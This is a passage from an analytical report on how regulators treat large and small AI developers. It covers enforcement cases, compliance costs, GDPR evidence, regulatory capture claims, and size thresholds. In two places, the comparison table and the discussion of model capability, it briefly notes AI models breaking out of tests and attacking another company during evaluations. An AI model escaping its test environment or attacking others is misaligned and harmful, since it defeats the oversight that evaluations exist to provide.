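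Nationality does not fully explain the Italian order, because the same authority had blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. DeepSeek also refused to accept that European law applied to it, which made a quick block more likely. The app's sudden popularity played a part too, since officials had little reason to worry about it before people in Italy were using it.

Nationality explains the bans on using DeepSeek on government devices much better. Australia, Taiwan and Texas all introduced one within weeks, citing security. Their main concern was that the app might expose data to the Chinese government, and a weaker Chinese chatbot would have raised the same concern. These governments also had little to lose, because they did not rely on DeepSeek for anything important.

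An incident set off the investigations into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. From 31 December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

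*Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that authorities in at least eight countries had taken action within a month. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, though Malaysia restored access after X added safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, Canada's privacy commissioner expanded an existing one to include xAI, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

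Size still mattered in the European case. The incident prompted the Commission to act, but it relied on duties that X has because its user numbers make it a very large platform. The Commission could not have used those duties against a small website offering the same tool. The EU has since closed part of this gap by banning AI systems that generate such images. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes it without mentioning any user threshold.

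The investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its Grok case in October, and in December Vergnolle described the European investigation as a test that the DSA had yet to pass. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other reasons, such as misleading "verified" badges and poor access to data. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission treated X's parent companies and Musk as one economic unit and addressed that decision to all of them, including Musk personally. A chatbot developer within a large group could face similar treatment.

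Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon began as a contract dispute. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government saw the company's ability to influence its own models as a security risk.

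A federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one in September 2026. In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government's argument could apply to a supplier of any size that keeps updating its model. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in insisting on limits. Dependence on a large developer doesn't always protect that developer, since the Pentagon would have had less reason to fight over a model it did not want to use.

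### The cases side by side

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. It also includes one case from earlier in the year, the Commerce Department's restriction of two Anthropic models, because officials were reacting to what the models could do. The last column is a judgement about the main cause, and several cases had more than one.

| Target | Proceeding | Stated reason | Outcome | Main cause |
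|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | FTC study, 2024–25 | Effect of partnerships on competition | Staff report | Size |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA merger review | Possible change of control | Closed in March 2025 | Size |
| Google | CMA market status decision, October 2025 | Power in search | Designation | Size |
| Meta and Google | EU antitrust cases, December 2025 | Excluding rivals; use of others' content | Formal investigations | Size |
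| OpenAI | DSA designation, August 2026 | More than 45 million search users | New duties from January 2027 | Size |
| Workado | FTC case, 2025 | False claims of accuracy | Binding order | Misleading advertising |
| Seven chatbot companies | FTC orders, September 2025 | Safety of children | Demands for information | Incidents |
| Large and small chatbot companies | Letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | Deaths and delusions | Demands for safeguards | Incidents |
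| Character.AI; OpenAI | State lawsuits, 2026 | Harm to users | Suits filed | Incidents, and probably size for OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC demands, October 2026 | Security incidents and consumer protection | Investigation continues | Incidents |
| About ten developers | AI Office safety requests, August 2026 | Outside testing and monitoring | Replies under review | Capability, after incidents |
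| About 20 developers or more | AI Office copyright requests, August 2026 | Missing training summaries | Requests sent | Missing documents |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | AI Office questions, November 2026 | Break-ins during testing | Replies under review | Incidents |
| X and xAI | Grok investigations, 2026 | Sexualised images | Temporary blocks in Asia; long investigations in Europe | Incident |
| DeepSeek | Italian order, January 2025 | Data protection | Block on processing Italians' data | Dispute over whether EU law applied, and nationality |
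| DeepSeek | Bans on government devices, 2025 | Security | Bans | Nationality |
| Anthropic | Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Risk of foreign misuse | Lifted after security commitments | Capability |
| Anthropic | Pentagon designation, 2026 | Supply-chain risk | Conflicting court rulings | Dispute |

Size is the main cause of the competition cases and of ChatGPT's designation, while incidents led to most of the safety and consumer cases. The quickest and harshest measures, such as blocks, bans and the Pentagon's designation, mostly came from incidents, nationality or disputes. This somewhat supports the idea that large companies attract many inquiries that end mildly, although several of the biggest cases are too recent to have ended.

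A list like this can't show how often large companies draw scrutiny compared with small ones, because it consists of cases that became news, and journalists write more about OpenAI than about Workado. Some inquiries stay confidential, and the AI Office has not published the full list of companies it questioned. Companies that officials considered investigating but left alone are also missing.

Even a complete list of investigations would need a baseline for comparison. If OpenAI had 60% of all chatbot use and 40% of the investigations, it would get less attention per user than its rivals, even if it faced more cases than any of them. The companies with the most users also tend to have the most capable models, which are the ones that can break out of a test and attack another company. To separate the effects of company size and model capability, a researcher would have to list every developer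 that released a model in a given year and record each one's size, model capabilities and known incidents before counting the investigations.

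## Do the costs of regulation favour large developers?

A company has to pay to comply with a law even if officials never investigate the company. It needs lawyers to read the rules, engineers to run tests and staff to write reports. Much of this work takes about as long at a small company as at a large one, so critics often say AI regulation protects the biggest developers from competition.

### The fixed-cost argument

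Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $5 billion. If both make a 10% profit before compliance costs, the law takes a tenth of the smaller company's profit and a hundredth of the larger one's. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 25% of it on compliance, and a laboratory that sells nothing would have to pay with its investors' money.

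The argument depends on how much of the cost is really fixed. If F is the fixed part and each dollar of revenue adds v in further compliance costs, a company with revenue R has a burden of:

F/R + v

Only F/R shrinks as the company grows. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, suggests that v can be substantial. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* cites survey evidence that compliance typically cost $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and up to $70 million for large ones. A large company at the top of that range paid about 41 times as much as a typical smaller one, so it spent a smaller share of its revenue only if its revenue was more than 41 times as high. That is true of the technology giants, but not of every large company.

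Legal risk also grows with company size. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that as of September 2022 Amazon, Meta and Google had received all seven of the largest GDPR fines. A very large company has more reason than a start-up to pay for careful legal advice.

### Estimates for AI laws

Published estimates of the cost of AI laws vary widely, partly because they concern different products. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the European Commission expected the AI Act to add 6–10% to investment in high-risk AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate of up to 17% of a system's total cost. Both figures predate the Act's rules on general-purpose models and mostly concern specialised products, such as software that screens job applicants.

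*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) cites an estimate that certifying a system would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or about 10–14% of its development cost. The percentages are high because many of these products are cheap to make; the estimate implies a project costing roughly €165,000. The same certificate would be a negligible expense for a frontier developer.

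*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, compares the cost of compliance for general-purpose models with the investment needed to build them. For each model, it adds up three costs: extra internal testing by a team of five for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system. It bases these estimates on San Francisco salaries, interviews with experts and costs in other regulated industries.

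| Training compute | Investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Both sides can use these numbers. Compliance costs only 1.7 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while the investment is 33 times as high. Most of the cost is therefore fixed, so it takes a much larger share of the smaller developer's budget. But even that developer spends little more than 1% of its budget on compliance.

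The shares depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. It also assumed €41 million in labour for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A lean developer would spend much less. At the price implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP model costs about $10 million. If the developer also spent $5 million on staff, the same compliance work would add roughly 7% to its budget.

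The Future Society also based these estimates on the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which it considered the most heavy-handed version under negotiation. It was arguing for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. The final Act's duties differ from the draft's and apply throughout a model's life.

American estimates of compliance costs are usually given in hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order, which would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Trade groups said this estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500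 a year per company.

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also asked chatbots to read the rule and estimate the work. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same method to the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act and reports 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Even at $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart gives for outside engineers, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2% of revenue for a company just above New York's eventual threshold of $500 million.

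Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic". Official figures can be badly wrong too. A 2018 federal review found that one paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

A company that complies with California's law has already done much of the work for New York's amended one. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that, because of this overlap, developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of federal preemption predicted.

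Outside audits are harder to price. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, nobody was yet carrying out full audits of frontier developers at the end of 2025, and outside evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts. A late 2021 audit of AI governance and several projects at the drug company AstraZeneca gives some idea of the work involved. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* reports that the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, although it was fairly light and included no technical tests of models. At an assumed $300 an hour, it would have cost about $600,000.

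The audits in Illinois's law may involve similar work, because the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest. The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments would cost more, but they would apply only to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Even if an assessor charged $30 million a year, the fees over those three years would be less than 1% of that spending.

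These sums exclude the cost of delay, which could be much larger. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that qualified people are scarce and that some auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Suppose a law required an audit before release, and a laboratory that spends $10 million a month had to wait two months for an auditor. It would spend $20 million while waiting, many times the likely fee. The state laws avoid this problem because they don't make release depend on an audit.

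### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the best-studied case of a technology law that may have helped large companies. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to companies of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018, the researchers used software that posed as a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular websites and record which vendors each one used. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep leading vendors than smaller ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. Google's and Facebook's services accounted for much of the increase.

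Across the whole market, both changes had disappeared by the end of the year. They lasted longer in advertising, the category regulators criticised most, where concentration first rose by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher at the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the short-run results because vendor use was already growing before the law and they had no clean comparison group. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until late 2020, so some websites may have gone back to their old vendors.

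In this study, websites decided which vendors to drop, and they may have kept the big ones because they expected better products or less legal risk. The study therefore doesn't show that small vendors went out of business because they couldn't afford to comply.

The fixed-cost argument fits apps better. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed.

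Janßen and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. A developer launches an app if

r > C

where r is the revenue the developer expects and C is the cost of development. The GDPR raised C by adding compliance work and lowered r by restricting targeted advertising. For an existing app, the developer already knows the revenue and only has to compare it with the cost of bringing the app into line, so the apps that leave are mostly ones that earn little. But nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so a fall in launches also prevents some future hits. The data support this: the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches.

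Janßen and colleagues estimate that the fall in launches would eventually cut consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by 32%. That figure comes from their model of the market, so it is less certain than the counts of apps. They also had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison, because the law covers developers outside Europe who serve Europeans.

Johnson's review describes the same weakness across much of the research, along with uneven compliance and enforcement. It still concludes that the GDPR hurt competition, partly by harming smaller firms more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that the GDPR's negative effect on profits was almost twice the average for small companies, while large technology companies like Facebook and Google had no statistically significant loss of profits or sales.

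### From apps to frontier models

The app results are probably weak evidence about frontier developers. If an app costs $10,000 to develop and compliance adds $5,000, the total cost rises by half, and many launches are no longer worthwhile. If a frontier model costs $100 million and compliance adds $1 million, the total rises by only 1%. That would deter only a developer that expected to barely break even, and the $100 million development cost is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of compliance.

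The GDPR also restricted how apps made money, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't directly reduce what a company can earn from its model. The GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, while American frontier AI laws exclude nearly all developers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses this last point to defend a much heavier duty, requiring developers to make a structured argument that their systems are safe. The paper argues that the duty would cover only a handful of well-resourced companies, which could absorb the cost, but acknowledges that frontier development may not stay so concentrated. If training costs fall tenfold and compliance costs stay the same, the 1% in the example becomes 10%.

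The results on website vendors may apply better to AI. A bank that buys access to a model can't easily judge how safe it is, so it may choose a famous supplier to protect itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that clearer rules on who bears AI risks will make businesses prefer audited models, and presents this as a benefit because it would reward careful developers. But it would also favour developers who can afford an audit over equally careful ones who can't.

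Some critics worry more about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, warned that the RAISE bill could slow "the entire AI stack". These start-ups would suffer if their suppliers raised prices or released models later. The price effect should be tiny, since even Rinehart's highest cost estimate is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest companies with the full set of duties. Delay is the more serious concern, and the letter objected mainly to the work the bill required before release.

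### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its own regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. One form is a rule that incumbents can easily afford to comply with but newcomers can't.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, responded to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. According to Gizmodo, Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic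 in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the accusation.

Sacks repeated it in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Even if Amodei said this, it would be better evidence of great confidence in Anthropic's technology than of a plan to use regulation against rivals. Both sides have money at stake. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups can profit from lighter rules.

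Supporters of the recent laws reply that the laws exempt the companies they are said to hurt, and so are unlikely to have been meant to hold back start-ups. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set a higher one. The committee's version of July 2025 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but extending it to less well-resourced companies would have required new legislation.

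Even groups that want stricter rules than these tend to exempt small companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding federal safety standards and government inspections, but only for developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Supporters also say that the laws mostly require what large developers already do. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said it would require few changes from most AI companies. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), the bill's two sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice.

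This is a good answer to the claim that the laws are too expensive, but a weaker one to the charge of capture. If a law copies what a leading company already does, that company pays almost nothing extra, while a rival without a safety team has to build one. The rivals that would pay the most may still be very large companies. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU code, and companies that don't sign have to show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (METR, 2026). A law modelled on Anthropic's practices could give Anthropic an advantage over Meta without affecting any start-up.

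Capture can also make rules too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries that companies will define safety on their own terms, so it wants developers to advise on standards but the government to write them. It would rely on private inspectors only once there is a market for them that can resist capture.

### What the companies have asked for

If large developers wanted regulation to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported laws with expensive duties and few exemptions. The closest example is Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. OpenAI's chief executive proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A licensing requirement can be a much higher barrier than a duty to publish a document, because a newcomer may have to wait for permission before it can sell anything.

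Altman also told the senators that new rules should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects. A high enough threshold would have exempted them, though it would have covered any newcomer about to become a serious competitor. OpenAI didn't keep pursuing the idea, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be "disastrous".

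SB 1047 was a better test than a proposal at a hearing, because California's legislators passed it in 2024 and the companies had to take a position. It imposed costly duties but exempted cheaper models. Most of the companies that it would supposedly have protected opposed it. OpenAI argued in a letter to the bill's author that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for substantial changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, largely on behalf of start-ups and open-source developers.

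SB 53 divided the large developers differently. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

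Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against New York's RAISE Act in November. When Governor Hochul signed it a month later, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and asked for a federal law.

By mid-2026 three leading developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had written proposals for federal regulation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. OpenAI's, published on 2 June, would put SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The federal law would include the Illinois audits, which OpenAI would have to pay for and most start-ups would not.

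Preemption would also protect OpenAI from any stricter law a state might pass next. A company can reasonably prefer one national rulebook because it is simpler, but it can also accept modest duties now to avoid heavier ones later. OpenAI's move from opposing SB 1047 to supporting these lighter laws fits both explanations, neither of which involves keeping out start-ups.

Most campaign spending has opposed state regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Bores as an early target when he ran for Congress. Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that favours stricter technology laws, says the super PAC is copying Fairshake, through which the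 cryptocurrency industry paid for attacks on its opponents. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry.

The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its donation was less than an eighth of the combined sum from Leading the Future and Meta, so most of the announced money came from companies and investors trying to prevent the kind of state laws that supposedly protect the largest developers. These were early commitments, and final spending may have been quite different.

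## What happens to competition when only large developers are bound?

Exempting small developers from a law spares them the fixed costs that burden them most, but a company that outgrows the exemption faces a sudden increase in costs. In California, a frontier developer with exactly $500 million in annual revenue has only light duties. If it earns one dollar more, it has to write, publish and follow a safety framework the next year. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to stop growing or to appear smaller than it is.

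### French firms with 49 employees

France has an unusually clear threshold of this kind at 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and report all employment contracts to the government every month. Collective dismissals also become more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. Their main results cover about 200,000 manufacturers, far more of which reported 49 employees than 50. In their model, a manager of ability α who employs n people at a wage w makes a profit of:

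αf(n) − wn, if n is 49 or less

αf(n) − τwn − F, if n is 50 or more

The function f(n) describes how output rises with staff, F is the fixed cost of the duties, and τ is a multiplier that raises the cost of each worker. The most able managers grow well past 50 employees and pay these costs, but slightly less able ones make more money by stopping at 49.

A fixed cost alone would produce a cluster of firms at 49 workers and a gap just above it. A cost per worker would also make every larger firm smaller than it would otherwise be. Garicano and colleagues found both patterns and estimated that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated a total loss of 3.4% of GDP, which is this large mainly because French wages can't fall enough to offset the cost, so unemployment rises. With fully flexible wages the loss would be 1.3%, and small firms would gain because they would pay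 lower wages and be exempt from the duties.

Other economists have disputed both the size of these costs and what the firms were doing. *Size-dependent regulations* (2014) fitted a different model to the French threshold. It found that the duties were equivalent to a one-time cost of about one year of an average employee's salary, plus a 0.04% payroll tax, and that removing them would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%.

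Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, argue that many firms just lied about their size. Employers report their headcount on their tax returns, but it doesn't affect their tax, so they risk little by misreporting it. When the researchers counted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, the cluster at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their headcount jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold.

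This worked partly because the declared figure was often the only public one, so unions and employees relied on it. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* headcount passed 49. Garicano and colleagues also got similar cost estimates with payroll data, because their method depends mostly on the shortage of larger firms and less on the cluster. But Askenazy and colleagues point out that such estimates assume firms above the threshold obey the law, which many evidently did not.

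The duties may also have reduced innovation. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, summarises a study by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen of more than 150,000 French firms. The study found that the duties held back innovation, measured by patent applications, at firms just below the 50-employee threshold. A firm that expects a successful invention to push it over the threshold has less to gain from inventing.

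### Banks just below $10 billion

American banks have a harder time lying about their size because examiners check their accounts. Under the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests, report to the federal consumer finance regulator, accept limits on debit card fees, and create risk committees with independent directors, according to slides by Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021). Further duties, including stricter capital requirements and a plan for winding the bank up if it failed, began at $50 billion.

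Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that banks clustered below the thresholds, and used the clustering to estimate what the rules cost. If a bank could earn an extra $6 million a year by growing from $9.9 billion to $10.5 billion in assets but chooses not to, the rules must cost it at least $6 million a year. The costs estimated this way were substantial, but well below what the banks had reported.

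### Would an AI developer hold back?

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how many AI developers would stop at a revenue threshold. Let L be the threshold, K the yearly cost of the extra duties, and m the share of each additional dollar of revenue that the company keeps as profit. Stopping at L pays only if the company would otherwise have earned less than:

L + K/m

If the revenue threshold L is $500 million, the annual cost of compliance K is $2 million and the profit margin m is 25%, a company gains by staying below the threshold only if its revenue would otherwise be between $500 million and $508 million. A company that could have had $520 million in revenue would lose more by turning customers away than by complying. Even if the duties cost $10 million a year, the range would end at $540 million. Few AI companies are likely to spend long in that range. A developer whose revenue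 triples every year might go from $200 million one year to $600 million the next, and its investors would object strongly if it slowed its growth to avoid the duties.

Delaying a sale costs a company much less than losing it. California counts revenue by calendar year, so a company on track for $503 million could try to move $5 million of sales from December to January and postpone its extra duties by a year. Accounting rules limit this, since they usually spread subscription revenue over the months of service.

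Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would enter the large tier only after spending $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. It could stay below that threshold by doing less research, but it might then miss the next breakthrough. It could also change what it calls research, since the bill excludes the cost of serving customers. Suppose a company spent $420 million on researchers and data, plus $800 million on chips used 75% of the time for development. Its development spending would be $1.02 billion. If it claimed the share was 70%, the total would fall to $980 million and it would stay out of the large tier. The French evidence suggests that companies are more likely to relabel spending than to cut research, especially since outsiders wouldn't see the figures.

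A compute threshold is the easiest kind to stay under without lying, at least for a developer only just above it. If a lean European company planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly over the EU threshold, cutting the run by 10% would save about $1.1 million in computing, at the rough price implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and perhaps €1 million in compliance. The largest runs grow fourfold a year, and at that pace the cut equals less than a month of growth in training compute. The company could probably make up for it with better data. It might not have to cut anything, because an estimate within the Commission's 30% margin of error could already be below the threshold.

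The leading developers would give up far more by staying below a threshold. If one of them kept its training runs just under 10^26 FLOP for two years while its rivals quadrupled theirs each year, it would end up with about a sixteenth of their compute. It might accept that if it expected reinforcement learning or distillation to improve its models instead, but then it would have a good reason to keep its runs small even without the law. The temptation to stay below a threshold is therefore strongest for modest developers near the EU's, because dropping just under it would barely reduce their models' capabilities.

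Published compute figures are too imprecise to show whether developers are already keeping models below the regulatory thresholds. If they were, an unusual number of models would probably fall just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and very few just above, but the typical error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates is more than enough to hide such a pattern. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, is about where a developer avoiding the EU threshold might stop, but a single model is not evidence that Alibaba was trying to avoid it.

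The AI Office's records wouldn't settle the question either, because developers have to notify it only of models above the threshold. Researchers would need an independent record to compare with developers' own figures, like the payroll data used in France. Cloud companies' logs of chip use would be a good candidate.

### Does risky work move to exempt laboratories?

A law that covers only large developers could change who does the most dangerous research. Researchers who dislike audits can leave for an exempt laboratory. A large company can buy a minority stake in a small one and wait for the results, since the laws count companies as one only when one controls the other or both have the same owner. Customers who want a model with fewer safeguards can go to a developer that hasn't promised any.

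The French research offers some support for the general mechanism. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the duties make larger firms hire fewer people, wages fall, and exempt firms take on some of the workers. In AI, exempt laboratories would similarly get cheaper researchers and chips. But the effect is noticeable only if the duties are expensive enough to shrink the big companies, and a few million dollars a year won't make Google rent fewer chips.

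The rise of the neolabs is weak evidence that researchers are leaving regulated developers for exempt ones. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence more than a year before California passed SB 53. That law, the oldest of the three state laws, has been in force for only eleven months, which is too short to show much about where people choose to work. Well-known researchers could also raise billions from investors without an exemption, so they hardly needed one as a reason to leave.

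Displacement would matter more if the duties became heavier. A company might accept having to publish a document but move a project elsewhere to avoid waiting months for an auditor's approval. The move could make the project more dangerous, because a small laboratory may have weaker security and fewer people responsible for raising concerns. Legislators can reduce the incentive to move by applying the most important duties to every frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act applies its incident reporting requirements and emergency orders this way, though a laboratory that stays below 10^26 FLOP would be exempt from both.

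### Does regulation make a supplier more trusted?

Large developers might also gain from being regulated. A hospital that can't judge a model's safety for itself may prefer a developer whose safety framework an auditor has checked and the state can enforce. A similar preference may explain why websites favoured leading vendors after the GDPR.

Banks cluster just below the $10 billion threshold, which is evidence against a large benefit from customers' trust. If that trust were worth more than the rules cost, banks would hurry across the threshold and cluster just above it. This evidence may apply less to AI, because deposit insurance protects most customers at banks of every size, so they have little reason to care how closely officials supervise a particular bank. A hospital that uses an AI model has no such insurance against the model being bad. Alvero and colleagues' method measures the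 cost of the rules after subtracting any benefits, which may partly explain why their estimates are lower than the banks' own.

An exempt developer can earn some of this trust by voluntarily publishing a framework, hiring an auditor, or signing the EU's code of practice, as dozens of companies have. But a developer that faces fines for breaking its promises can more easily show that it will keep them when they become inconvenient.

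Governments are large customers too, but a reputation for caution doesn't guarantee their business. Anthropic was among the first developers to publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, and the Pentagon still designated it a supply-chain risk.

The value of an audit is much clearer when a regulator requires one before giving a company access to something it needs, as the European Commission has done with Google's search data.

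### Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act covers only the largest platforms, because of their power over the businesses and users that depend on them. Many of its duties are meant to help rivals. Companies that the Commission has not designated as "gatekeepers" have no compliance costs under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

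The Commission designates a company for particular services, which have to fall into categories listed in the Act, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes two sets of tests:

- **Financial size:** at least €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion
- **Users:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, for three years running

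A company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also investigate a company that does not meet the numerical tests and designate it because of its market position. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two biggest cloud providers in Europe, are gatekeepers although neither meets those tests, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Together they have about 55% of the European market, and many AI developers rely on them for computing power. The final decision was still pending when TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* relayed a report that it was weeks away.

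This power weakens the incentive to stay just below a threshold, because a company that does so may still have to meet the duties. But it also leaves growing companies unsure whether the Act will apply to them.

By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven gatekeepers (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) and 23 of their services, none of which was an AI chatbot. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains that a developer can't become a gatekeeper for its AI service unless the service fits one of the listed categories. The most likely category is "virtual assistants", and the Commission promises in its *DMA Review* to assess whether some AI services belong in it. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act does not make OpenAI a gatekeeper.

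### Google's search data

The DMA already affects competition in AI through the services it covers. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google how to share search data with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

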